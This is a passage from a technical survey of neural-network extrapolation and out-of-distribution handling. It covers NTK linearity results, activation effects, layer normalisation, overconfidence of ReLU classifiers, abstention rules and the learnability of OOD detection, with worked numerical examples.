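where X is the set of training inputs and **y** their labels. This is the Gaussian process formula with a prior mean of zero. Unlike the distance-based kernel in the earlier example, the kernel of a ReLU network grows with the size of the input, so the prediction can grow too.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, used this regime to prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer approaches a straight line along every ray. For a direction v, they compare the outputs at tv and at (t + h)v. As t grows,

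$$f\big((t+h)v\big) - f(tv) \;\to\; \beta_v h,$$

and the slope between the two points is within ε of $\beta_v$ once t is of order 1/ε. Roughly, doubling the distance halves the limit on the slope error. The slope $\beta_v$ depends on the training data and the direction, and the theorem does not guarantee that it matches the true rule.

They also trained networks of finite size and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range. The lines always accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the predictions (R² > 0.99). This alone doesn't prove that the predictions were linear, because a straight line also accounts for about 99.3% of the variation in x² between x = 3 and x = 6. But the same pattern appeared across many depths, widths and training settings, and the networks failed on curved targets, as they would if they extrapolated in straight lines.

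Wu and colleagues extended the linear result to fully connected networks with more layers. They also proved that, in the NTK regime, networks that multiply features together extrapolate along a ray as polynomials of limited degree, so gradient descent doesn't always lead to linear extrapolation.

### When the line is the right one

In experiments by Xu and colleagues, ReLU networks did not extrapolate quadratic, cosine or square-root functions. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) work through the quadratic case in *Exactness at Inference*. If a ReLU network learns x² from inputs between −3 and 3, its slope near the right edge is about 6, so it continues as roughly 6x − 9. This gives 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36, and 591 at x = 100, where the true value is 10,000.

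With suitable settings, the networks successfully extrapolated the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the inputs. This function has kinks, but it is straight along every ray from the origin. The networks also successfully extrapolated linear functions across a wide range of settings.

Even for a linear function, the training data must cover enough directions. Xu and colleagues prove that in the NTK regime, a network with one hidden layer converges to the correct linear function as the number of examples grows, if the support of the training distribution contains a connected set that meets every ray from the origin. A cube around the origin satisfies this condition. With d inputs, as few as 2d examples can also suffice, if there is one on each side of the origin along each of d perpendicular directions.

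The toy problem does not meet this condition, because its four training inputs are all positive. Just two pairs, (1, 2) and (−1, −2), would meet the version of the condition for chosen examples, which would guarantee that the network learns y = 2x everywhere.

The experimental results matched the theorem. Errors on linear targets were small when the training data covered all directions and much larger when one input was fixed or some inputs took only negative values. Ordinary linear regression needs less varied data because it fits only linear functions. Xu and colleagues suggest that their condition helps explain why spurious correlations hurt extrapolation. For example, if camels appear only in deserts in a photo collection, the training data has no examples in the direction of a camel on grass.

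According to Rocha and colleagues, extrapolation succeeds only if the network can represent the true rule exactly and the training data determine which of its possible functions is correct. A ReLU network trained on an interval that contains the kink of |x| extrapolates that function almost perfectly. It can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but it cannot learn the other forty-seven from training on three. These requirements explain successes well once the true rule is known, but they are less useful beforehand because the training data cannot show whether there is another kink outside their range.

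### Other activation functions

Replacing ReLU changes how a network extrapolates. Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolated best when the activation function resembled the target function. Networks with tanh units, which flatten out in both directions, extrapolated a tanh target if the training range was wide enough. Two-layer networks with quadratic units extrapolated a quadratic target, but four-layer networks did not, since stacking squares produces higher powers. Cosine units were so hard to train that the researchers tested them only on targets with one or two inputs.

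*Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (Dakhmouche and Gorji, 2025) shows that networks with one input and tanh or sigmoid units approach a constant exponentially fast as the input moves away from the training interval. The rate depends on the weights, so the output may keep rising for some distance before it levels off. In the x² example, where the true function is 9 at both edges of the training range, Rocha and colleagues found that a sigmoid network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

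A network that uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers, can grow in both directions, although a single GELU unit is nearly straight on one side and nearly zero on the other. To fit x², a network generally needs units facing both ways. Rocha and colleagues trained one with 64 units, 34 facing right and 30 facing left. At x = 200 and x = −200 it returned about 1,100 and 1,180, compared with a true value of 40,000. In a further test, 14 of 15 networks also grew in both directions.

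Dakhmouche and Gorji ask why physical laws extrapolate so much better than networks. A network trained only on smooth fluid flow predicts turbulent flow poorly, while the Navier–Stokes equations describe both. They attribute the difference to a lack of variety in the network's building blocks, and they measure that variety using the differential equations the blocks satisfy. To test this, they combined sigmoid subnetworks of different depths and compared the combined network with a standard one.

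| Task | Standard network, squared error | Combined network, squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Sine | 1.172 | 0.082 |
| Complex periodic function | 1.592 | 0.416 |
| Quadratic | 0.218 | 0.149 |
| Tanh | 0.0018 | 0.0076 |
| Electricity data, shortest window | 15.0 | 11.5 |
| Electricity data, longest window | 12.18 | 12.04 |

The combined network did better on everything except tanh, but the experiments were small, and on the electricity data the advantage almost vanished at the longest window. A sum of sigmoid networks also flattens out eventually, so the new design can only delay the problem. The results suggest that a network's building blocks affect how well it continues a pattern near the data, but they don't show that variety alone would let a network discover a physical law.

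### Building the non-linearity into the network

A ReLU network can extrapolate a curved or branching rule if its designer builds the non-linear step into the architecture. Xu and colleagues show this with graph neural networks, which process nodes joined by edges, such as towns joined by roads. The network keeps a list of numbers for each node and repeatedly updates it from the neighbouring nodes. A small ReLU network computes what each neighbour contributes, and most designs then add the contributions.

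One task is to find the shortest route to each town. The Bellman–Ford algorithm does this by repeating the update

$$d_k(u) = \min_{v}\big[\,d_{k-1}(v) + w(v,u)\,\big],$$

where $d_k(u)$ is the shortest distance to town u using at most k roads and w(v, u) is the length of the road from v to u. If the graph network takes the minimum over neighbours, its ReLU part only has to learn to add two numbers. Addition is linear, so the network can also handle roads longer than any in training. If the graph network adds the contributions instead, the ReLU part has to imitate the minimum, and it will generally fail outside the training range.

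Xu and colleagues tested this on graphs with new sizes, structures, edge lengths and node features. Networks with a built-in minimum extrapolated well, but the usual networks, which use addition instead, did not. Results were similar when the task was to find the largest number of edges at any node and the built-in operation was a maximum. The choice of operation mattered much less on graphs like those in training, so a designer who checked only ordinary test accuracy could easily miss its effect on extrapolation.

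The training graphs also had to vary enough. On the task of finding the largest number of edges, networks trained only on cycles or ladders did worse because every training graph had the same answer. For shortest paths, errors were larger when the training graphs had very few or very many edges.

Designers can also put the non-linear step into the input. In a simulation of bodies attracting one another, Xu and colleagues supplied the gravitational term for each pair of bodies, which the network would otherwise have computed from masses and positions. The added term contained no new information, but it improved predictions for new masses and distances. Both methods require the designer to know something about the true rule, for example, that route-finding uses a minimum or that gravity follows an inverse-square law.

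### What would justify a straight continuation

When the designer doesn't know the rule, a weaker assumption can still support continuing the trend. Suppose the true slope at x = 4 in the toy problem is 2, and that the slope changes by at most M per unit of x. At a distance d beyond x = 4,

$$\big|f(4+d) - (8+2d)\big| \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}Md^2.$$

At the query, the straight line's value is 201. This is the middle of the possible range, so predicting it gives the smallest worst-case error. With a limit on the slope itself, the best prediction from the same four pairs was the nearest label, 8.

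The possible error grows with the square of the distance. At the query, the prediction of 201 can be off by up to about 47 if M = 0.01 and about 466 if M = 0.1. The training pairs determine neither M nor the slope at x = 4.

*Improving predictions by nonlinear regression models from outlying input data* (2020) gives a small example in which a straight continuation worked comparatively well. The networks were trained on 100 noisy points from the function y = x + 0.2x². With three different activation functions, extending the network's slope from the edge of the data came closer to the true function than the network's own extrapolation did. The function bends only gently, but even a straight line with the correct slope at the edge would be off by 0.8 two units beyond the data and by 20 ten units beyond it.

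### New combinations of familiar values

Some inputs are outside the training support even though each of their parts appears in the training data. A rule is additive if its output is the sum of separate contributions from each part of the input. Suppose a restaurant prices pizzas this way, and a small plain pizza costs 8, a large plain one 12 and a small mushroom one 10. The large size adds 4 and mushrooms add 2, so a large mushroom pizza costs 14, even if nobody has bought one before.

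*Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) reports a condition from Dong and Ma (2022) for predicting new combinations under an additive rule. The condition uses a graph with a dot for each size and each topping, and a line between a size and a topping if the training data contain that combination. Extrapolation is possible if the graph is connected. In the pizza example, lines join small to plain and mushroom, and large to plain, so the graph is connected. If the data contained only small plain and large mushroom pizzas, the graph would have two separate pieces. We could then raise the charge for small by 1 and lower the charge for plain by 1 without changing the known prices, but the predicted price of a small mushroom pizza would rise.

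For numerical inputs, *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) uses an additive model, with one term per input, and limits how fast each term can change. The uncertainty then depends on how far each value is from the training values for that input. A new patient may be unlike every earlier patient overall but close to one in age and another in blood pressure, and an additive model can use both. It gives no extra help when a value lies far outside the training range for its own input, as 100.5 does in the toy problem.

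The additive assumption also rules out interactions. Suppose patients in tests of two drugs took only one at a time. A term proportional to the product of the two doses would be zero in every test, however large its effect when a patient takes both drugs. These tests cannot rule out a dangerous interaction without a further assumption.

### Using noise to see past the edge

Random variation can sometimes carry information about what lies just outside the data. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) compares two ways noise can enter a problem. In the usual model, Y = g(X) + η, the noise η is added to the output of the function g. In the paper's alternative, Y = g(X + η), it is added to the input.

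Suppose g(x) = x², the training inputs run from 1 to 3, and the noise is symmetric and lies between −1 and 1. If the noise is added to the input before g is applied, the outputs at x = 3 range from 2² = 4 to 4² = 16. The largest output reveals g(4), although no training input exceeds 3. If the noise is added to the output instead, the values at x = 3 range from 8 to 10 and give no information about g(4).

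A learner that does not know the size of the noise can work it out from the spread of the outputs.

1. The middle output at x = 3 is 9, because g is increasing and the noise is symmetric around zero.
2. The largest output at x = 2 is also 9, so the noise must be able to raise the input from 2 to 3, which is one unit.
3. The same noise can raise the input from 3 to 4, so the largest output at x = 3, which is 16, must be g(4).

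Engression trains a network to match the whole distribution of outputs at each input instead of only the average. Shen and Meinshausen prove that, with unlimited data, it recovers the true function up to $x_{\max} + \eta_{\max}$, where $x_{\max}$ is the largest training input and $\eta_{\max}$ is the largest noise value. This requires the noise to be added to the input before the function is applied, and the function to be smooth, non-linear and strictly increasing or decreasing. Under the same assumptions, ordinary regression can give any value just outside the training range.

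More noise therefore helps, but the gain may be small compared with the distance to the query. If the slope can be at most 2 and the query is 96.5 units beyond the data, functions that match everywhere in the training range could disagree by up to 193 at the query. Engression with noise of up to one unit reduces this to 191. The original toy problem has no noise, so engression would not help there.

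Shen and Meinshausen also examine the case where the noise acts on the output. For a quadratic rule observed at only two input values, engression approaches the straight line through the average outputs at those points. If the true rule is x + x² and the inputs are 1 and 2, it approaches 4x − 2. At x = 10 this gives 38, while the true value is 110. They call the line a useful fallback because ordinary regression could return anything, but the line may be far from the true rule.

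In a test on air-quality data, Shen and Meinshausen predicted one pollutant from another after training on the lowest quarter of the input values. Engression made good predictions for some distance beyond the training range and then began to drift. Ordinary regression with the same network designs gave widely scattered predictions outside the range, and the scatter grew with the number of layers. Shen and Meinshausen believe that noise on the input is a realistic assumption for many datasets, but a user would still need a reason to believe it for the data at hand.

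*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) applies the same idea to problems such as drug tests, where each training example varies only one input. The model adds the separate effects of the inputs to one or more interaction terms, each of which applies a non-linear function to a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. If the interaction part always rises or always falls with the noise, and some further conditions hold, single-drug data determine the outputs for combinations of doses within the tested ranges. The networks do not enforce all of these conditions, and it is hard to tell from single-drug data whether the model has the right number of interaction terms.

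### Keeping the output bounded

A designer may care more about preventing extreme outputs than about finding the right continuation. One option is layer normalisation, which takes the numbers inside one layer, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling a very large input roughly doubles those numbers, but normalisation cancels almost all of the change.

*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single layer normalisation step can keep a network's predictions bounded. The result covers infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained to convergence on squared error. Without layer normalisation, the expected output grows without limit for some training sets as the input grows. With one layer normalisation step anywhere in the network, the neural tangent kernel Θ stays bounded however large the input is.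 The prediction is a sum of kernel values with fixed weights, so it also stays bounded for any finite training set.

The bound applies to the average over random starting parameters, not to each trained network. It assumes that no training example is redundant under the kernel. The main proof covers ReLU and similar activations. An extension covers almost all popular activations, as well as other architectures that begin with a linear layer followed by layer normalisation. Ziomek and colleagues warn that the bound may be loose.

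They also prove that the result depends on training, since some networks with layer normalisation fit the training data as well as possible and still give arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere. The guarantee holds because gradient descent from a random start avoids such networks in the NTK regime.

In experiments on sine, linear and quadratic functions, finite ReLU networks without normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the predictions of those with normalisation soon flattened out. The position of the normalisation step made little difference. The unnormalised network extrapolated the linear function better. Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded prediction may be wrong and that some problems require continuing a linear trend.

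Layer normalisation improved predictions on two real datasets. In the first, networks were trained to predict a structural property of smaller proteins, then tested on larger ones. The networks with layer normalisation had an R² of 0.50 on the larger proteins, compared with 0.31 for a standard network and 0.27 for XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. All scored about 0.6 on proteins like those in training. The standard network made more extreme predictions, which suggests that the trend it learned did not continue in the larger proteins.

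In the second task, networks estimated people's ages from photographs after training on four of a dataset's five ethnicity labels. On the fifth group, every network with layer normalisation did better than the one without. The best had an R² of 0.47, well below its 0.68 on the groups it was trained on. These results support using normalisation on those tasks, but they do not show that flattening out is a better default in general.

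### Diverging and constant predictions

Rocha and colleagues argue that straight-line growth and the drift towards the optimal constant solution (OCS) both occur, but in different settings. Networks diverge when they have low-dimensional inputs, an unlimited numerical output and no normalisation. Softmax outputs, normalisation and high-dimensional inputs favour a constant.

The kind of shift also matters. The linear theorems apply to inputs that keep growing along a ray, whereas the drift towards the OCS appeared mostly with blurred, noisy or restyled images, whose pixel values have fixed limits.

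| Network | Shift | Typical prediction |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU or GELU, numerical output, no normalisation | Input grows along a ray | A straight line that usually keeps rising or falling |
| Sigmoid or tanh | Input grows along a ray | Levels off at a constant |
| ReLU with layer normalisation | Input grows along a ray | Stays bounded |
| Deep image classifier | Blur, noise or a new style | Often moves towards the class shares |

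A constant prediction can differ from the average answer. For inputs spread evenly from −3 to 3, the average of x² is 3, but the sigmoid network levelled off near 20 and 23. A softmax output stays between 0 and 1, but the scores behind it can diverge, which pushes the network's confidence towards 1 as the input moves along a ray.

Ziomek and colleagues suggest a reason why image networks seldom diverge. Their proof of unlimited growth uses training inputs that point in broadly similar directions, whereas random high-dimensional inputs tend to be nearly perpendicular. This explanation is less convincing for raw photographs. Their brightness values are never negative, so two photographs often point in similar directions.

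Rocha and colleagues also claim that falling back on a constant may be the more dangerous error, because a believable middling value raises less suspicion than an obviously extreme one. They argue this in one sentence and do not test it. The claim is plausible when a person reviews the outputs. A doctor who sees a predicted age of 400 will ignore it, but may accept a prediction of 45 for a patient of 80.

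The case for continuing the trend is much weaker when a machine acts directly on the network's output. Ziomek and colleagues describe a robot arm whose network sets voltages from camera images. An unusually bright image could produce an extreme voltage, and the arm might do damage before anyone noticed. A moderate voltage might also be wrong, but it would be less likely to break the arm. A constant output can even be the safest, as when a network trained to predict rewards defaults to abstaining.

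Diverging predictions are not always easy to spot either. At x = 4, just outside the training range, the line 6x − 9 gives 15, which is close enough to the true value of 16 that it would not look suspicious. Predicting a constant does not limit the size of the error. The sigmoid network's output is bounded, but its error on x² is not, although Rocha and colleagues describe the error as bounded. At x = 100, a prediction of 20 is wrong by 9,980, while the ReLU network's 591 is wrong by 9,409.

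It also matters less how suspicious an output looks if the system checks its inputs. In the unit-conversion version of the toy problem, a check that rejects outputs outside the range of the training labels would accept the average answer, 5, and reject the correct answer, 201. A check on the input would flag x = 100.5 whichever answer the network gave.

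## Expressing uncertainty or declining to answer

A check on the input can flag x = 100.5, but someone still has to decide whether the system should answer.

### When abstaining pays

Suppose a correct answer earns +1, a wrong one −4 and abstaining 0, as in the image experiment by Kang and colleagues. If an answer is right with probability p, giving it earns on average

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-4) = 5p - 4.$$

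This is above zero only if p is above 0.8, so the system should answer when its chance of being right exceeds 80% and abstain when it doesn't. More generally, if a correct answer earns r, a wrong one costs c and abstaining earns a, answering is better when

$$p > \frac{a + c}{r + c}.$$

This is often called Chow's rule. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) cites C. K. Chow's 1970 analysis of errors and rejections as early work on abstention. A classifier with many classes applies the rule to its most probable class.

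A similar rule applies to numerical answers. Under squared error, the best answer is the mean of the possible values, and its expected loss is their variance. The system should therefore abstain when the variance is larger than the penalty for abstaining.

Both rules require reliable probabilities. A classifier that reports 99% confidence has an expected score of 0.95 if it answers, but if it is right only half the time, its average score will be −1.5. In the toy problem, the Gaussian process that reverted to the average predicted a mean of 5 and a variance of 5 at x = 100.5. If the penalty for abstaining is 10, it should answer under the rule, because its expected squared error is only 5. In the unit-conversion version, its actual squared error is 196², or 38,416.

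### Why a ReLU classifier becomes confident far away

ReLU classifiers generally do not give trustworthy probabilities for very large inputs. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the network's confidence arbitrarily close to 1. The proof uses the fact that ReLU networks are piecewise linear.

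1. Once the multiplier t is large enough, the raw score of each class is a straight line in t.
2. The class with the steepest line pulls ahead, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to t.
3. The softmax turns a growing lead into a probability that approaches 1.

With two classes and a lead of 0.1t, the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-0.1t})$, which is 73% at t = 10 and 99.995% at t = 100. It passes the 80% threshold at about t = 14, and for larger t the classifier answers under Chow's rule.

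The theorem covers networks whose class scores are piecewise linear, including those with convolutions, skip connections and max or average pooling. It also requires that no two classes have the same linear part in any region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition, since they can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating it unless its output is constant. "Almost any input" excludes only the rare directions in which two classes tie for the steepest slope.

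Temperature scaling, a common way to correct overconfidence, divides all the scores by a fixed number before the softmax. Dividing by 10 moves the point where confidence in the example passes 80% from t = 14 to t = 139, but the confidence still approaches 1 as t grows. Raising the abstention threshold also only delays the problem.

A classifier can be right to be confident far from its training data. Suppose a network learns from parcels of 1 to 4 kg whether a parcel exceeds a limit of 2.5 kg. A parcel of 100.5 kg does, so a confidence of 50% would be a mistake. Hein and colleagues call low confidence far from the training data a minimal requirement for any classifier, but that is too strong as a general rule. The theorem is worrying because confidence rises far from the data whether or not the learned rule still holds.

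The theorem only partly applies to images because pixel values have a fixed range, usually 0 to 1, so nobody can scale an image up indefinitely. Networks can still be overconfident on images of random noise, however. Hein and colleagues looked for the smallest multiplier that gave such images 99.9% confidence. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the scaled images were no longer valid pictures, but when the researchers forced the pixels back into the permitted range, at least 98.7% of the images still received a confidence above 95% on each of the four datasets they tried.

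A network can also be overconfident on ordinary pictures that haven't been scaled. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 95% on its own test images and 80% on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes. The drop is consistent with the drift towards the class shares, but 80% is still far above each class's 10% share. A threshold low enough to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

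A radial basis function (RBF) network, by contrast, builds its scores from terms that shrink as the input moves away from each training example, so all the scores become equal far from the data. Hein and colleagues give a formula for how far the input must be for the class probabilities to be nearly equal. With ten classes and one plausible choice of constants (γ = 1 and α = 100 in their notation), every class has a probability between 9% and 11% once the input is about 2.6 units from all the training examples. The network's designer builds in this uncertainty, as does the designer of a Gaussian process with a distance-based kernel.

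### Training on noise

One remedy is to show the network inputs that are certainly unfamiliar and train it to be unsure about them. Hein and colleagues made such inputs by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then blurring the result and restoring its contrast. Half of each training batch was noise. The loss had two parts,

$$\text{cross-entropy on real images} \;+\; \lambda \times \text{average of } \max_k \log q_k(z) \text{ over noise images } z,$$

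where $q_k(z)$ is the probability the network gives to class k. The second part is lowest when all the classes are equally probable.

In a stronger version, an algorithm first changes each pixel of a noise image by up to 0.3 to make the network as confident as possible. Training then lowers the network's confidence on the altered image. The table gives the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10. "Adversarial noise" is noise altered in this way at test time.

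| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise | Worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Adversarial noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

The remedy hardly changed the error rate on CIFAR-10 itself. It works on noise and, more surprisingly, on house numbers, but it does not help with CIFAR-100, whose photographs of other objects look much more like the training images. A deployed photo classifier is also more likely to receive unfamiliar images of this kind.

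The theorem still applies to these networks because training does not change the architecture. Worst-case noise training raised the median multiplier needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.5 to about 3 × 10¹⁵ on MNIST, but left it at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

### An extra class for unfamiliar inputs

Developers can also add a "none of these" class to a classifier and train it on unrelated pictures. On its own, this doesn't prevent confident answers far from the training data. The new class's score changes linearly there, like the others, and in many directions the score of one of the original classes will rise faster.

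Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, therefore give the extra class a score that grows faster. If $G_i(x)$ are the features in the network's last hidden layer, the score is

$$z_{\text{extra}}(x) = \sum_i w_i\, G_i(x)^2 + b, \qquad w_i > 0.$$

When the features grow in proportion to t, the original classes' scores grow at most like t, while the extra class's score grows like t². If an original class scores 5t and the extra class 0.01t², the extra class overtakes it at t = 500. Rashid and colleagues prove that in a ReLU network, the extra class eventually has the highest score along almost every direction, but their theorem doesn't give the value of t at which this happens.

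The PreLoad method was tested on noise scaled by 10,000, with each detector's threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. Ordinary networks accepted more than 99% of the scaled noise, while PreLoad accepted none. Outlier Exposure, a popular method that trains networks to give every class equal probability on unrelated pictures, accepted between 57% and 100%.

Realistic images were harder for PreLoad to reject. Averaged over six test sets, it accepted 6.0% of the unfamiliar images when the familiar ones came from CIFAR-10 and 25.9% when they came from CIFAR-100. Ordinary networks accepted 51.1% and 77.2%. A network with an extra class and an ordinary linear score did about as well as PreLoad, at 5.7% and 27.5%. The squared score therefore seems to solve the problem of far-away inputs, while the improvement on realistic images comes mostly from the 300,000 auxiliary pictures used in training.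 Those pictures have to resemble the unfamiliar inputs that the network will later receive, so a designer needs a suitable collection.

Rashid and colleagues also point out that networks with layer normalisation avoid arbitrarily high confidence, because their scores stay bounded. But bounded scores can still produce very high confidence. For example, a lead of 10 gives a confidence of 99.995%.

### Averaging over the last layer's weights

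Ordinary training returns a single set of weights. A Bayesian method keeps a probability distribution over many sets and averages their predictions, so confidence falls when the predictions disagree. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) shows that doing this for the last layer alone can be enough to stop a two-class network's confidence from reaching 1.

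They put a Gaussian distribution around the trained last-layer weights. If the lead of one class over the other then has mean m and variance v, the averaged confidence is approximately

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{|m|}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}v}}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

As the input grows, m grows like t and v like t². The square root in the denominator therefore also grows like t, so the ratio levels off. In the earlier example, where the lead was 0.1t, giving the slope of 0.1 a standard deviation of 0.1 lowers the confidence at t = 100 from 99.995% to 83%.

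That is still above the 80% threshold, so the classifier would answer. With a standard deviation of 0.2 the limit falls to 69%, and with 0.05 it rises to 96%. The theorem guarantees that the limit is below 100%, but how far below depends on how uncertain the weights are.

This uncertainty depends partly on the shape of the loss around the trained weights and partly on a prior variance that someone must choose. A larger prior variance lowers confidence everywhere, including near the training data. Kristiadi and colleagues chose a value that kept confidence high on held-out familiar images and low on random noise. Their main test used the same kind of noise, scaled up, so the results partly reflect that choice.

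In a test with the two CIFAR-10 classes that the network confused most, average confidence fell from 98.9% to 50.6% on noise scaled by 100, but also from 96.3% to 76.4% on familiar images. The method doesn't move the decision boundary of a two-class network, so its answers on familiar images are no less accurate, but a system that declines to answer below 80% confidence would now decline many of them.

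The theorem covers only two-class problems. In experiments with all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the last-layer method cut confidence on noise scaled by 2,000 from 98.7% to 17.4%, and reduced it much less on familiar images. On MNIST, the method left the confidence on noise at 99.9%. A version that treated every layer as uncertain, which needed more computation, lowered this to 55.6%.

The same three researchers address the ceiling in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) by adding a Gaussian process whose variance grows like t³. The ratio in the formula then shrinks towards zero, and the confidence approaches 50%. The addition works on already trained networks and has little effect near the data.

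A more basic objection is that Bayesian uncertainty measures disagreement only among functions to which the prior gives substantial probability. Consider two Gaussian processes for the toy problem. One, with a distance-based kernel, predicts 5 at x = 100.5, with a standard deviation of 2.2. The other allows only straight lines through the origin, with a prior variance of 1 for the slope and a noise variance of 0.01, and predicts 200.9, with a standard deviation of 1.8. Both apply Bayesian inference correctly to the same four pairs and have similar standard deviations, yet their predictions differ by almost 196. Making a network Bayesian is therefore not enough to ensure appropriate uncertainty far from the data. The prior over functions must also be right for that region, which the training pairs cannot confirm.

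### Distance to the nearest neighbours

A system can use the nearest training examples to flag unfamiliar inputs as well as to assign labels. Sun and colleagues run the new input through the network, rescale its feature vector to length 1 and measure the distance to the k-th closest training vector. The system treats the input as out-of-distribution if that distance exceeds a threshold. They usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images are accepted, so choosing it requires no unfamiliar examples.

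When the network was trained on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, this detector wrongly accepted an average of 31% of unfamiliar images across five test sets, compared with 38% for Mahalanobis distance and 58% for plain softmax confidence. Training the network with a contrastive loss, which draws together the features of images in the same class, lowered the detector's figure to 11%. On ImageNet, the contrastive version wrongly accepted 38%.

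These averages combine very different results. With ordinary training on ImageNet, the detector accepted 12% of close-up textures but 76% of pictures of places. Rescaling the feature vectors reduced the share of unfamiliar images accepted in the ImageNet tests by about 61 percentage points. Without rescaling, familiar images can be far apart from each other because their feature vectors tend to be longer than those of unfamiliar images.

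Rescaling can make the detector insensitive to an input's magnitude, which matters for the inputs in Hein and colleagues' theorem. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying an image by t multiplies its features by t, and rescaling cancels that factor exactly. The detector therefore gives the original image and one scaled by 10,000 the same distance. This may be harmless if scaling only brightens a picture of a cat, but it is a serious flaw if the input's magnitude is what makes it unfamiliar.

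Sun and colleagues prove that their rule matches an estimate of the best possible detector, assuming unfamiliar inputs are equally likely everywhere outside the dense regions of feature space. The dogs that landed among the cats in an earlier example violate that assumption.

### Whether detection can be learned

All of these methods fail in some cases, and Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no method can work in general. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm, trained only on familiar examples, approaches the best achievable error as it sees more of them, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions in some collection. No algorithm does this if the collection contains all pairs.

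One obstacle is that both processes can produce the same kinds of input. Suppose both sometimes produce blurred photographs of animals. The best decision about such a photograph depends on which process produces more of them, but the training data contain examples from only one process.

Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs come from distributions that don't overlap, a model may be unable to learn to tell them apart. For example, the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 could come from a process that produces only whole numbers, in which case 2.5 is out-of-distribution (OOD), or from one that produces any number between 1 and 4, in which case it isn't. More data helps distinguish these two processes, but if any pair of non-overlapping distributions is possible, there is always some possibility the data cannot exclude. Fang and colleagues conclude that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection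 algorithm". They also identify cases where detection is learnable, such as when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, identify conditions under which detection is learnable. They agree that separate supports are not enough, and show that this holds even when the required number of examples can differ from one distribution to another. But detection is learnable if unfamiliar inputs always lie more than some known distance from the support of the familiar ones, or if the supports are separate and either distribution has a sufficiently smooth density.

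Their detector accepts an input only if it would be familiar under every distribution consistent with the data and the assumptions. With a known gap τ, the detector accepts everything within τ of a training example. If τ = 1 in the toy problem, it accepts inputs from 0 to 5 and flags 100.5. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, so all its mistakes are false alarms.

False alarms can be very common in high dimensions. Suppose that familiar inputs are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, that τ is 0.1, and that distance means the largest difference in any coordinate. Each training example then covers at most a smaller cube with sides of length 0.2. Covering the full cube takes at least 5 examples in one dimension and at least about 9.8 million in ten. Real images occupy a much smaller part of their space, which may be why simple detectors often do well. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest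 that common benchmarks have helpful properties of this kind.

The two papers are compatible, because a designer can build a detector with a guarantee when something is known about where the unfamiliar inputs lie, but not otherwise. Relatedly, the earlier theorem comparing detection with nearest-neighbour labelling shows that a detector will flag rare familiar inputs until the training set includes some.

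### Being unsure and being out-of-distribution

Li and colleagues object to how most detectors work, even where detection is possible. These detectors use a classifier's confidence to judge whether an input came from another distribution, but that confidence reflects how sure the classifier is about which known label to give. A cat-or-dog classifier can have low confidence on a blurred picture from the training distribution and high confidence on a picture of an aeroplane.

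Distances between features have a similar weakness, because the features can lack some of the information needed to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues showed this by training an "oracle" on the features of both kinds of image, which no real detector could do. For four networks trained on ImageNet, even the oracle could not fully separate the two kinds on difficult test sets.

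Other information was present but hard to use. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space improved the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the useful directions differed between sets of unfamiliar images, and choosing those that suited one set made detection worse on others, so a designer can't choose the right directions without knowing what unfamiliar inputs to expect.

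More elaborate methods have not clearly solved this. Li and colleagues reported in 2025 that the simplest score, the highest softmax probability, still tends to match the best results, even on newer benchmarks that separate unseen classes from changes in style. They also argue that larger models, more data, Bayesian methods and training on outliers do not remove the mismatch between the two questions.

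Half of this objection does not apply to abstention. Chow's rule depends only on the probability that the answer is right, not on why that probability is low. A system should decline to classify a picture too blurred to recognise, even if it came from the same process as the training data. It should answer when it can recognise a cartoon cat, even if it learned only from photographs.

The confident mistake about the aeroplane remains a problem. The probability of being right is a product:

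$$P(\text{right}) = P(\text{one of the known classes}) \times P(\text{right class} \mid \text{one of the known classes}).$$

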